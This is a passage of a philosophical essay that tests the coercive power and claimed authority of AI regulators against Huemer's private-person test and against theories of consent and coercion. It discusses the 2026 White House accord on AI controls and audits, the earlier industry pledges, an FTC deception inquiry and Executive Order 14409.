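The institute could not insist on doing the testing itself. If the developer hired another laboratory whose tests were just as good, the institute would no longer have a reason to use force. Likewise, a state agency could reject testers for being incompetent but not for being private.

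The permit provision is harder to justify without special authority because it reverses the burden of proof. A private enforcer needs evidence before using force, but a developer who needs a permit can't begin a run until the agency is satisfied, even if nobody there has read the application. Some permit requirements would still be justified, depending on how dangerous an unexamined run is and what the agency does during the wait.

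| Action under the permit provision | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Holding every very large run for a week's examination | Passes if the average danger is high | At 400 expected deaths per run, as in the earlier screening example, a week is a small price |
| Stopping a run that failed a reliable test | Passes | The enforcer has evidence about this run |
| Holding a run for 18 months because of a backlog | Fails | Hiring more examiners would be milder |
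| Refusing a run that a reliable test has cleared | Fails | No evidence of a threat remains |
| Fining a developer over an incomplete form | Fails, unless the missing facts bear on safety | The form itself protects nobody |

The translation company's fine is harder to judge. By the time the agency collects it, everyone may know that the model was harmless, in which case the fine's only remaining purpose is to keep the threat credible to other developers. A lifeboat passenger could hardly demand $50 on shore from someone who had refused to help bail, if the boat turned out to be sound. But a threat that nobody carries out soon stops working. That might justify a modest fine, but not a crushing one.

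### Why a pass creates no duty to obey

When a lifeboat is sinking, its passengers ought to bail. A man who orders them to bail at gunpoint gives them another motive, but they already had the duty. In the same way, a developer with a dangerous model already ought to hold it back. Enforcement that would be permissible for a private person doesn't add a duty to obey a rule just because the state issued it.

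An agency may be right to stop a company that has no duty to stop, because the agency acts on what it can see from outside and the company may know more. Suppose the translation company trained its model only on engineering manuals and has solid proof that the model can't do chemistry. The agency may hold the run until it has seen the proof, even though the company may have no duty to wait.

A lot depends on whether the company knows that its model is safe. Reckless developers also feel sure of this, and a developer that is merely confident still puts other people at risk. Its ordinary duty not to endanger them may require it to check its work and let outsiders check it too. A company with proof can usually settle the matter by showing it to the agency. If the agency refuses to look, it loses its permission to use force, because reading the proof would have been a milder step than force.

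### Technology that lets one person destroy the world

Huemer himself describes a danger that might justify a very intrusive state. In *The Case for Tyranny*, Huemer (2020) argues that almost any technology that can do great good can also do great harm, and that technology keeps getting more powerful and cheaper to use. An AI system that can work out how to save lives can also work out how to kill people. A cheap gene-editing machine might let an amateur change how a pet looks, or make a virus that spreads like Covid-19 and kills like AIDS. If the trend continues, one person will eventually be able to kill everyone. Somebody among eight billion people would want to, and Huemer is nearly certain that humanity would be gone within a year.

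Like Bostrom, he counts future people when he measures the stakes, though he puts their number at only 100 trillion. With that estimate, a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity this century would mean an expected loss of 100 million lives.

Huemer is not happy with any of the remedies he considers. Governments have so far managed to control nuclear weapons, but they may not foresee every other way to cause a catastrophe. Defences also depend on foreseeing the threat, and they usually cost more than attacks. By his account, the US defence secretary Robert McNamara told the Soviets during the Cold War that if they built a missile shield, the United States would build more missiles. The remaining option is to watch everyone all the time, including government officials. Huemer asks his readers for a better idea, but when one suggested monitoring machines instead of people, he answered that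 people would disable the software.

All of this is consistent with his argument against authority. If a passenger may use force to save a lifeboat, someone may surely use it to save the world, and needs no special standing to do so. But his position is harder to defend here because the emergency would last as long as the technology did, so the state could not stop using force as the passenger can once the boat is safe. The least coercion that prevented disaster might be permanent surveillance, and the people under it would notice little difference between a state that claimed authority and one that did not.

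The proportion condition also becomes very easy to meet. If a one-in-a-million suspicion counts as 100 million lives, almost any restriction is proportionate, and only the requirement of good evidence still limits the enforcer.

Another problem is that the private-person test permits everyone to do what it permits a government to do. If it allows a government to conduct mass surveillance, it also allows any company that could do so equally well. Most people would want to reserve that power for a public body that answers to voters, but this would give the state the special standing that Huemer denies it has.

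### How far the test can stretch

Huemer's test does not inherently favor small government, though libertarians use his argument to oppose most regulation. When the danger is large enough, the test permits compulsory testing, security inspections and delays to training. It could permit much more if other serious harms also count.

In the Cato Unbound symposium, the philosopher Nicole Hassoun described a woman who lives by picking through a rubbish dump in the Philippines. Hassoun thinks that if a corporation had a monopoly on a drug that would save her life, others might be justified in forcing it to sell at a price she could afford. Huemer replied that even a supporter of the welfare state would object to being robbed for Oxfam. But he conceded that some programmes for the desperately poor may be justified, and that the case against them is much weaker than the case against most other things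 governments do. Given that concession, how much coercion is permissible depends heavily on how bad a harm is and whether force would prevent it.

Caplan's main complaint is that the book contains too little about such facts. It goes straight from denying authority to defending anarchy, and Caplan wanted chapters in between on topics such as paternalism, imperfect information and externalities, which are harms that fall on outsiders. A dangerous model causes this kind of harm, so those chapters would probably have been the most useful ones for an AI regulator.

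### Whether a state is like a private person

Bas van der Vossen, a philosopher who sympathises with Huemer's views, questions the comparison itself in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *On the Method of Huemer’s The Problem of Political Authority*. He imagines giants who are much stronger than humans but also calmer and less biased. It would make sense to let the giants do any justified coercion, so the rules for them might differ from the rules for everyone else. If states are like the giants, we can infer little about what a state may do from what a villager may do.

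Huemer answers that the state's agents are ordinary people with ordinary biases. He also doubts that the giants could create duties just by telling people what to do. His reply is persuasive about duties. An agency's skill is a reason to let it enforce the rules, but the same reason would apply to an equally skilled private institute.

Van der Vossen points out that his example also supports stricter rules for states. A neighbour may step into a mild family quarrel, but a giant who did so and lost his temper might kill the whole family. Likewise, an agency that can switch off every data centre in a country should need better evidence before acting than a private institute that can block one release.

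The test also relies on intuitions. Most people can picture a leaking boat, but few have firm intuitions about a one-in-2,500 chance that a piece of software will lead to a million deaths. So the test is most reliable for AI rules that resemble familiar cases, such as stopping a known danger or taking money for a good cause.

### A right to make some mistakes

Renzo changes the lifeboat example so that the boat is sound but the passengers can't swim and must row to land. They have to agree on a direction, and Bob is in charge. Renzo thinks Bob keeps his authority if he honestly chooses a route that is longer than necessary, because nobody could do the job without making some mistakes. But Bob can't order the passengers to dance for him, since dancing has nothing to do with reaching the shore. Van der Vossen similarly argues in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *On Legitimacy* that a right to rule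 may include a right to do some wrong, so a few unjustified laws don't show that a state is illegitimate.

Huemer, in *Michael Huemer Responds to Critics, Part 1*, replies with the example of a farmer who is the only person able to grow food. If the farmer steals a little girl's lollipop, the theft is wrong even though society needs him. This is a good answer to anyone who defends the levy or the content provision by saying that the country needs an AI agency. It is less convincing about mistakes made in the course of the job, because choosing the route is part of Bob's job and stealing lollipops is not part of the farmer's.

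Huemer's conditions leave some room for honest mistakes, because the passenger with the gun needs a plan that is well justified, even if it turns out to be wrong. Suppose the agency used the best available evidence and still set its size threshold ten times too low. A private institute could have made the same mistake in good faith, so the agency may enforce the threshold until the translation company demonstrates the error. On Renzo's view, the agency could keep enforcing the threshold until it corrected the error, and the company would normally have a duty to comply in the meantime. Legislatures can take years to amend a statute, so the disagreement could affect many developers.

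Danny Frederick's *A Critique of Michael Huemer's 'The Problem of Political Authority'* (2015) suggests how someone might defend that duty. It argues that Huemer's objections overlook an explanation of authority according to which great social benefits depend on the state having it. On such a view, developers might have to obey an outdated threshold for a while to preserve those benefits. Its defenders would have to show that the benefits would be lost if developers ignored clearly mistaken rules.

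### A classical liberal's case for a limited state role

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, opposes nearly all AI regulation, including rules on algorithmic pricing and bans on AI development. He also doubts that AI will wipe out humanity. But in Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes* he accepts a role for the state in preventing catastrophes that people cause by misusing AI, such as cyberattacks on hospitals and power plants.

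Ball gives four reasons. Catastrophes are very bad, and defending the country is one of the main purposes of having a state. Companies also have too little incentive to prevent damage far beyond what they could pay for. His last reason, which he thinks may be the most important, is that the state will get involved whatever libertarians say. He fears security officials will try to keep the best models for themselves, so he would rather define a narrow role for the state now, with private institutions between it and the labs.

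The size of the damage and the weak incentives fit the private-person test well, since they help to show that the threat is serious and that lawsuits are not a sufficient milder means. The appeal to national defence would not persuade Huemer, because it depends on the assumption that the state already has a special job. Ball's prediction about security officials gives sceptics a reason to support a limited scheme, but it can't make the scheme's coercion permissible, just as one gang's likely seizure of a laboratory wouldn't entitle a less violent gang to seize it first. Ball's private institutions suit Huemer's position, provided that developers can choose among competent testers and officials use force only against real dangers.

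### What the other sources of authority must supply

Most of the rest clearly fails the private-person test. Huemer (2013) imagines a man who demands money from his neighbours for a charity that helps his poor nephews and nieces, and locks up those who refuse. The levy provision takes developers' money for research in much the same way. Huemer also argues that no private corporation could threaten to imprison people for consuming unhealthy things, and most of the user-protection provision fails for the same reason.

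The rule that domestic users come first resembles the law sought in a story by the French economist Frédéric Bastiat, which Tom Palmer retold in the symposium. An ironmaker whose neighbours buy their nails in Belgium plans to shoot the metalworkers who trade at the border. Then he remembers that the legislature in Paris can stop the trade for him. The content provision is no easier to defend, since a private person would have no excuse for fining a newspaper over its political slant.

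A source of authority can justify such rules only if the state has it and the private safety institute lacks it. It must also cover the particular developer and the particular provision. To give the translation company a duty to wait for its permit, it must apply even when the company knows that its model is safe. The developer's consent is the most direct candidate, because a company that had freely agreed to pay the levy could not compare the agency to Sam.

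## Whether developers' consent gives the state authority

A surgeon who cuts someone open commits a serious assault unless the patient agreed to the operation. Consent also separates collecting someone's money from robbing them. If the translation company had signed a contract to give 2% of its revenue to public research, the agency could collect the money without robbing the company, and so could a private foundation with the same contract.

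Consent can also justify rules that prevent no harm, because adults may bind themselves to nearly anything. A developer could promise to keep its models politically neutral, or to give the government a month's early access, and would then be obliged to keep that promise even if it proved pointless. In principle, consent could therefore support all six provisions of the example law. It would also satisfy most sceptics, since a state that relies on a contract claims only what a private person could claim. Huemer accepts that real contracts bind, but denies that citizens have made one with their governments.

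### Who can agree on a company's behalf

Consent must be a free, informed and communicated act. Even assuming for now that nobody threatened the company, the other conditions are harder for a company to meet than for a person. The first difficulty is establishing who acts for the company.

Officers legally bind a company when they sign something within the authority that the company gave them or appeared to give them. If an intern at the translation company emailed the agency to accept the levy, the email would not bind the company. The chief executive's signature is normally enough for ordinary business, but a promise to hand the company's best model to a government may need a board vote.

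Whether the signature also binds later management depends partly on what a company is. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation with settled ways of making decisions can be an agent with obligations of its own. Others think a company is only the people in it. But hardly anyone denies that a company still owes its debts after the manager who borrowed the money retires, and its promises to a regulator should likewise remain binding when management changes.

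In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), a classic statement of consent theory, John Locke denied that a father could bind his children by his own agreement. New managers differ from those children because they could have found out what the company had promised and turned the job down. People who buy shares later can also check first. Shareholders who already held shares when the chief executive signed have a stronger complaint, but they had left such decisions to the directors. So a signature within the chief executive's powers also binds the next chief executive. A pledge is more likely to fail because the signer lacked those powers or because its wording was too loose to bind anyone.

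### What the company agreed to, and for how long

Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, doubts that consent works when people don't know what they are consenting to. Small developers face this problem. Nolan (August 2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller AI labs were unhappy about rules they could not see. A lab that agreed to "follow federal standards" without seeing them would have agreed, at most, to what it could reasonably expect them to contain.

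People sometimes agree in advance to rules that others will write later. Members of a chess club accept that its committee may change the tournament rules, but they have not agreed to let it take a tenth of their salaries. Similarly, a developer that joined a testing scheme has probably accepted future changes to the tests, but the agency would need new consent to add a levy.

Consent also has to be public enough for others to know about it. In one of Lazar's examples, a woman going abroad lets a friend use her car, and a neighbour sees the friend about to drive off. Unless the friend has the keys or some other proof, the neighbour has reason to stop what looks like a theft. A secret agreement between a laboratory and a ministry would cause the same problem, because the engineers on duty could not tell whether the official asking for the model had any right to it.

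Lazar adds that people can withdraw consent, and that withdrawal reverses its effect. This is true of permissions. A company that lets inspectors into its data centre may normally require them to leave the next day. A promise is harder to withdraw, since only the recipient can release the person who made it. A developer that promised five annual payments still owes the remaining three if it changes its mind after the second. A pledge with no end date is usually best read as allowing the company to leave after giving fair notice.

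### Tacit consent and doing business in a country

Most developers have never signed an agreement to obey the state, so anyone who bases the state's authority on their consent has to infer that consent from their conduct. Silence can count as agreement. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), A. John Simmons describes a chairman who tells his board that the next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections. Nobody objects, so everyone has agreed to come on Tuesday. Simmons holds that their silence counts as agreement because the members know it will be taken that way, have time and an easy way to object, and would not suffer badly for objecting.

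Philosophers have long looked for such agreement between people and their state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007), Socrates argued that his long residence in Athens committed him to obey its laws, even when they condemned him to death. Locke thought that anyone who owned land in a country, lodged there for a week or travelled on its roads had tacitly consented to its government. David Hume replied that this was like saying that a man carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard, even though he could leave only by jumping into the ocean.

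Hume's reply has less force against companies. A laboratory in Seoul that opens an office in Canada chose to enter the country, probably with a lawyer's advice, and can leave by closing the office. The translation company looks more like Hume's passenger, who was carried aboard asleep, if its founders, staff and customers all live in one country. But even then it would only have to leave a market, which is easier than leaving a home.

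Simmons's other conditions are harder to meet. Nobody understands selling software in a country as agreeing to its AI law. Huemer adds that an act can signal agreement to a scheme only if the person believes the scheme would not otherwise apply to them. The agency would fine the translation company for training without a permit whether or not it used the public roads, so using them does not signal agreement to the permit requirement. In ordinary life an explicit refusal defeats any tacit agreement, but the company would face the same fine even if it wrote to the agency to reject the permit provision.

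The argument also seems circular. A shop can post a sign saying that customers who enter agree to bag searches, because it owns the premises. If a gang posted the same sign on a public street, residents would not consent to searches by continuing to live there. Similarly, a state can treat a company's presence as consent only if it already has the right to set conditions for being there, which is the right that consent was supposed to establish.

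Some dealings between developers and the state involve real agreement. A developer that rents time on a government supercomputer, or wins a defence contract, accepts the terms. The founders of a company also ask the state for limited liability, which stops creditors from taking the owners' houses if the company fails, and they accept legal conditions in return. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the US Supreme Court held that a corporate charter was a contract which a state could not rewrite, and states responded by reserving the right to amend later charters.

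The translation company has therefore arguably agreed to future changes in company law, such as new rules on how its directors vote. But a permit requirement for large training runs has little to do with limited liability. It would also apply to a partnership that never asked for limited liability and to a foreign company that got it from another state.

### Consent that a company would have given

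Some philosophers ask what reasonable people would agree to, rather than what they have agreed to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Immanuel Kant regarded the social contract as an idea for judging whether a state is legitimate, and did not think that the state's subjects had consented. On this approach, whether a developer does business in a country hardly matters, because one can ask what the developer would have accepted wherever it operates.

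Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. In his example, a man who didn't know the value of his painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday he learns that it is worth much more. Nobody can make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have accepted that price on Monday. Likewise, a start-up that would have traded half its future profits for computing power in 2023 doesn't owe half its profits today.

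Doctors rely on hypothetical consent when they operate on an unconscious patient because they cannot ask, and they would have to stop if the patient woke up and refused. The agency does not have this justification, because it can ask the translation company, and the company has already refused.

Still, a rule is more likely to be a good one if reasonable developers would accept it. If nearly every developer would prefer compulsory testing to a race in which careless rivals gain by skipping it, that counts in favour of requiring tests. But then the rule's benefits or fairness support it, and the developers' hypothetical agreement doesn't give the state any additional authority to enforce it.

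### Estlund's normative consent

David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), defends a version of consent theory in which nobody needs to have agreed. Everyone accepts that a "yes" can be void, for instance when somebody says it at gunpoint. Estlund thinks that a "no" can be void as well. After a plane crash, a flight attendant tells an unhurt passenger to do as she says so that they can help the injured. The passenger refuses to take orders from her. Estlund's argument about him has three steps:

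1. The passenger had a duty to accept the attendant's authority, so it was wrong to refuse.
2. A refusal that is wrong in this way is void, just as forced agreement is void.
3. The passenger is therefore under the attendant's authority, as if he had agreed to it.

Estlund calls this normative consent, and it fits some AI emergencies well. Suppose a runaway model is shutting down hospitals, and officials need every large data centre to follow one plan for the next two days. The translation company probably ought to put its data centre under their direction, and on Estlund's view refusing would not free it from their authority. Normative consent would support the permit provision only if the company had a much broader duty to accept the agency's direction for years, in normal times, and under a badly set threshold.

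Refusing consent often seems to be effective even when the refusal is wrong. If a man promises to lend his brother his van and then refuses out of spite, he behaves badly, but his brother still may not break into the garage to take it. This example is about taking property, whereas Estlund uses normative consent to explain the power to impose duties and treats permission to coerce separately. Under his theory, the translation company could therefore have a duty to wait for its permit without the agency being entitled to collect the fine.

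Consent also seems unnecessary to explain the authority. The passenger ought to help the injured, and the attendant is the person best placed to organise the help, which already seems to explain why he should do what she tells him. In the same way, whatever would oblige a developer to accept an agency's authority, whether danger, fairness or the need for a common plan, may well oblige it to obey directly. Doing business in a country could matter, because a company that trains very large models can create emergencies that a bakery cannot. But the duty would then come from what the company does and would not depend on its agreement.

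### The White House accord of September 2026

Express consent is the only kind that clearly changes what a state may do, and several large developers have recently given some. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

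1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep the model from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

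The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, some were already doing some of these things or had promised to.

The accord contains no penalty. When a reporter asked Trump whether it was binding, he said it was "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* takes the phrase to mean that political and reputational pressure back the commitment. A company that broke its word might face such pressure, but a promise can also be morally binding in the sense that it is wrong to break it, whether or not anyone applies pressure. A signatory that never hired an auditor would act wrongly in this sense,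 but the White House could not fine it, because none of the companies agreed to fines. Brennan imagines a council whose rules people ought to obey but which may not use force, and the accord is close to a real case of this.

It is less clear how much the companies promised. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, writes that the companies "should" put the controls in place, which is the language of advice. But the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) ends more firmly, with the statement that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. This looks like a promise, but its terms are loose. A company could call its controls "robust" on its own judgement, and hire an "independent" auditor that depends on it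 for most of its income.

A meeting on 3 December made the commitments more precise. According to CNA (2026), members of the administration's AI task force and the six companies agreed on these dates:

| Deadline | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
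| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have the independent board committee meet and review compliance |

Dates at least let an outsider tell whether a company has kept its word. The board meeting is the most softly worded item, but it matters most for corporate consent. OpenAI's president, not its chief executive, signed the accord, and Musk signed for a company that is now part of SpaceX. A board that sets up a committee to check compliance is treating the accord as the company's own commitment. A new chief executive could then hardly dismiss it as a predecessor's gesture.

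Of the six provisions in the example law, the signatories have accepted something like the testing provision, along with a few rules about their own boards, but not permits, levies, government access or neutral content. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn "these steps" into law. That shows some openness to a law on audits, but it is hardly agreement to a law that nobody has written.

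### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

The accord had two well-known predecessors. In July 2023, the Biden White House published voluntary commitments for companies to test their models' security, share information and develop ways to detect AI-generated content. Sixteen companies eventually signed. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* describes mixed results. A year later, *MIT Technology Review* had found progress on security testing and watermarks, but less on publicly reporting what models could do. It is also uncertain how much of this progress the companies would have made without the commitments.

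After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their commitments. Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. If the companies made these commitments to the government, a new president could release them, but not if they made them to the public.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised that before the next summit, in February 2025, they would publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. By the deadline, several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had published such a policy, but others had not. There was no penalty for missing the deadline. Each company also chose its own limit, so a company could keep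 the promise and still run risks that most people would reject.

### Whether the state can punish a broken pledge as deception

A signatory that breaks its pledge might still face a penalty for misleading its customers. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 test, as set out in the National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle*, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably about something material, to the consumer's detriment.

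Suppose a signatory tells hospitals that an independent auditor checks its models, though it has never hired one, and a hospital buys the product for that reason. This clearly meets the test. The case would be harder to make against a company that signed the accord in good faith and then missed the deadline, because a sincere promise isn't false when someone makes it. The FTC would have to show that the company never meant to keep the promise, or that it let customers go on believing in an audit that wasn't happening. The word "should" in the accord would help the company's defence, while the language about building trust with customers would help the FTC.

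The FTC was already investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and others when the accord was signed, so the accord did not prompt the investigation. The FTC confirmed it on 30 September, the day after the signing. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, reports that the work had been going on for months and that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* gives some reason to expect action over false claims, because the FTC still pursues companies that lie about their AI products, though it has cut back enforcement over what those products can do.

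The FTC does not need a company's consent to punish it for lying about its audits, because fraud harms other people and even Huemer would let a private person resist it. But this authority covers only deception, so it cannot do everything that consent could. If a signatory announced on its website that it no longer employed an auditor, it would deceive nobody from then on. It might still be breaking its promise, but the FTC could not use the law on deception to make it have audits.

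The FTC is also trying to extend the idea of deception. In a proposed policy statement of July 2026, it argued that consumers expect AI systems to give accurate answers without undisclosed ideological agendas. A developer that quietly adjusts its model's answers, even to comply with a state law, may therefore deceive them. This is reasonable where a developer has advertised its model as neutral. But if officials can treat merely selling a chatbot as a promise of neutrality, they can impose much of the example law's content provision and say that the developer agreed to it. A developer could presumably still avoid this by disclosing its slant.

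Companies may make fewer pledges if officials punish broken ones more readily. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), from the law firm WilmerHale, already advises clients to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators.

### Developers who ask for regulation

Some developers have gone beyond pledges and asked for laws. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain scale. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a proposal OpenAI published in June 2026 for federal rules that would, among other things, write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Amodei said in September 2026 that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. If Congress passed a licensing law, an official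 might claim that these companies had consented to it.

In most cases, calling for a rule would not amount to consenting to it. Someone who campaigns for higher taxes has not agreed to pay more before the law changes. A company that calls for a law is making a proposal to legislators, usually on the understanding that its competitors will have to comply too. Amodei's remark is even further from consent to a permit, because an industry could slow down in many ways that involve no permits. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* says that the choices it discusses should be made through democratic processes, so OpenAI did not treat its own approval as the source of authority.

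A company's support for a rule carries some weight if the legislature passes what the company asked for. A company that lobbied for a licensing requirement and then trained a model without a licence would be in a poor position to complain about the fine. If rivals had slowed down because it assured them that it would accept licensing, it might also owe it to them to comply. But its support covers only what it requested, so a company that called for a testing requirement has not accepted a levy in the same law.

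Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree to limit development. He has also warned, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them from competition. But bad motives don't cancel consent, since people who sign contracts out of greed must still keep them. A more serious problem is that most of the burden of the licensing a large laboratory calls for may fall on others, and OpenAI can't accept a permit requirement on behalf of the translation company.

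### Companies that refuse and people nobody asked

Consent binds only those who give it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and executives of the software company Palantir attended the White House meeting but did not sign. The accord therefore imposes no duties on their companies. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, dismissed it, calling self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Even if every signatory kept its word, the accord could miss most of the danger.

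To see how, suppose that nine careful developers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster this year, and a tenth, careless developer has a 1 in 100 chance. These figures are invented. The expected number of disasters is

9 × 0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.0109.

The nine careful developers sign an agreement that halves their risk, and the careless one refuses. Total risk falls by only about 4%, to 0.01045. If the careless developer alone halved its risk, the total would fall by about 46%. The state may still stop the careless developer to protect other people, but it cannot appeal to consent. A levy is harder to justify, because a company that refuses to pay may threaten nobody, and then the state cannot appeal to protecting other people either.

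A developer's consent also cannot waive the claims of outsiders. Lazar makes this point about online platforms, which can use the data some people share to work out things about others who never agreed to share anything. Lazar regards such consent as doubtful because "we ourselves lack authority to sign others up to suffer the costs". The same problem arises between developers and states. Suppose a developer accepts an annual audit in return for an agency's promise not to interfere with the developer's releases. If one of its models later injures hospital patients, the patients keep every claim they had before, since neither the developer nor the agency could give those claims away.

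Taken literally, though, Lazar's remark would cast doubt on almost every contract, because most contracts leave someone else worse off. A better test is whether the agreement takes away something an outsider has a right to. If a developer agrees to the levy and raises its prices, its customers pay more, but they had no right to the old price. If it agrees to give the government access to its systems, it can open up its own models but not its customers' private conversations. If it agrees to serve domestic users first, a foreign hospital that has already paid for access can still demand what it bought.

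## Whether agreement under threat of sanctions counts as consent

A man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint agrees, in a sense, but the robber gains no right to the money. A man who pays his plumber only because the plumber threatens to sue also pays under pressure, yet the plumber may keep the money. When a developer signs an agreement with a government that can fine it or take its products off the market, the developer could be in either man's position.

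### Offers, threats and baselines

In his essay "Coercion" (1969), Nozick distinguished offers from threats. An offer leaves a person better off than they would otherwise have been if they accept, while a threat leaves them worse off if they refuse. Whether a proposal is an offer or a threat therefore depends on the situation it is compared with, which philosophers call the baseline.

Nozick's baseline was the normal and expected course of events, where "expected" can mean either what usually happens or what morally ought to happen. He imagined an owner who beats his slave every day and now proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does an extra task. This is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with what the owner owes the slave, which is not to beat him at all. Nozick called it a threat because he thought that when the two baselines differ, the one the victim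 would prefer should count.

In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer used the moral baseline, comparing the position people would be in if they refused with the position they were entitled to. The plumber's customer was never entitled to free repairs, so a lawsuit takes nothing he was entitled to. Wertheimer also thought that a wrongful threat voids an agreement only if the person had no reasonable alternative to accepting. If an official demanded an improper $500 fee and the translation company signed away a year's access to its models to avoid it, the agreement might still be valid, because the company could have paid the fee and sued to get it back.

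Suppose the agency asks the translation company for a month's early access to its next model. The table shows how the request changes depending on what happens if the company refuses.

| If the company refuses, the agency will | The company was entitled to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold cheap time on a government supercomputer | Nothing from the supercomputer | Offer |
| Block a model that failed a reliable safety test | No release of that model | Warning of something the agency may do anyway |
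| Block a model that nobody has reason to suspect | Release it | Threat |
| Cancel export permits that its rivals keep | The same treatment as its rivals | Threat |

Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer doesn't depend on how much pressure it creates. A $50 million contract may sway a company far more than the threat of a $50,000 fine, but the contract is still an offer.

### The circularity argument

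Suppose the company signs because the agency would otherwise fine it $5 million, and an official later cites the signature as the source of the agency's authority.

If the agency was already entitled to impose that fine for refusing access, the company signed freely, just as the plumber's customer paid freely. But the agency then had that right before anyone signed, so the right can't have come from the agreement. If the agency was not entitled to impose the fine, the company signed under a wrongful threat and the agreement is void. Either way, the agreement can't justify the fine, and the official needs some other source of authority for it.

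Blackmail complicates the first half of this argument. A man may report his neighbour's tax fraud, but he may not demand $1,000 for keeping quiet about it. Likewise, the right to impose a sanction for one purpose doesn't include the right to threaten it for any purpose. Even if an agency may hold back a dangerous model until the developer fixes it, it may not use the delay to make the developer pay the levy.

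Some developers would also have signed without any threat. On Nozick's account, a threat coerces people only if it is part of their reason for acting, so a laboratory that signs only because it has long wanted government testers consents freely, even if the agency also threatens it. But a laboratory that signs out of fear has good reason to claim the same motive. A state that wants to rely on consent would do better to withdraw the threat than to guess why a laboratory signed.

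### What an agreement can still add

A signed agreement can be useful to a state that already has the right to act. For example, a statute might require "adequate" testing, while an agreement names the laboratory and the tests and sets a 14-day limit. The developer then has a duty to meet that limit, which the statute alone did not impose, and both sides can tell when either breaks the agreement. Negotiating also gives the agency information about what the developer is building, and the agency may find that it can drop some restrictions.

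An agreement can also create duties that the law does not impose. Suppose an inspector closes a restaurant because it has rats, then lets it reopen a week early after the owner agrees to monthly pest control, which the law does not require. The owner's promise is binding because the inspector gave something in return: permission to reopen before the owner was entitled to. But the inspector would not be entitled to demand free dinners for officials, or to keep a clean kitchen closed until the owner signed an agreement.

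### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to design a "voluntary framework" with AI developers. Developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", whom the government would help choose. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to attack computer systems.

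Officials in the administration disagreed over whether testing should be voluntary, and those who wanted it voluntary won. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that Trump had cancelled a stricter version more than a week earlier and that some officials still wanted compulsory testing. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, got the voluntary framework and the 30-day limit, and pushed for a clause against mandatory licensing.

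That clause is narrower than many people on both sides have assumed. It provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models. It does not stop agencies from using powers they already have, and another section expressly preserves those powers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the framework as stopping short of formal licensing, and notes that because it is voluntary, it would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. Under the order alone, developers face no penalty for declining.

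### The export-control directive of 12 June

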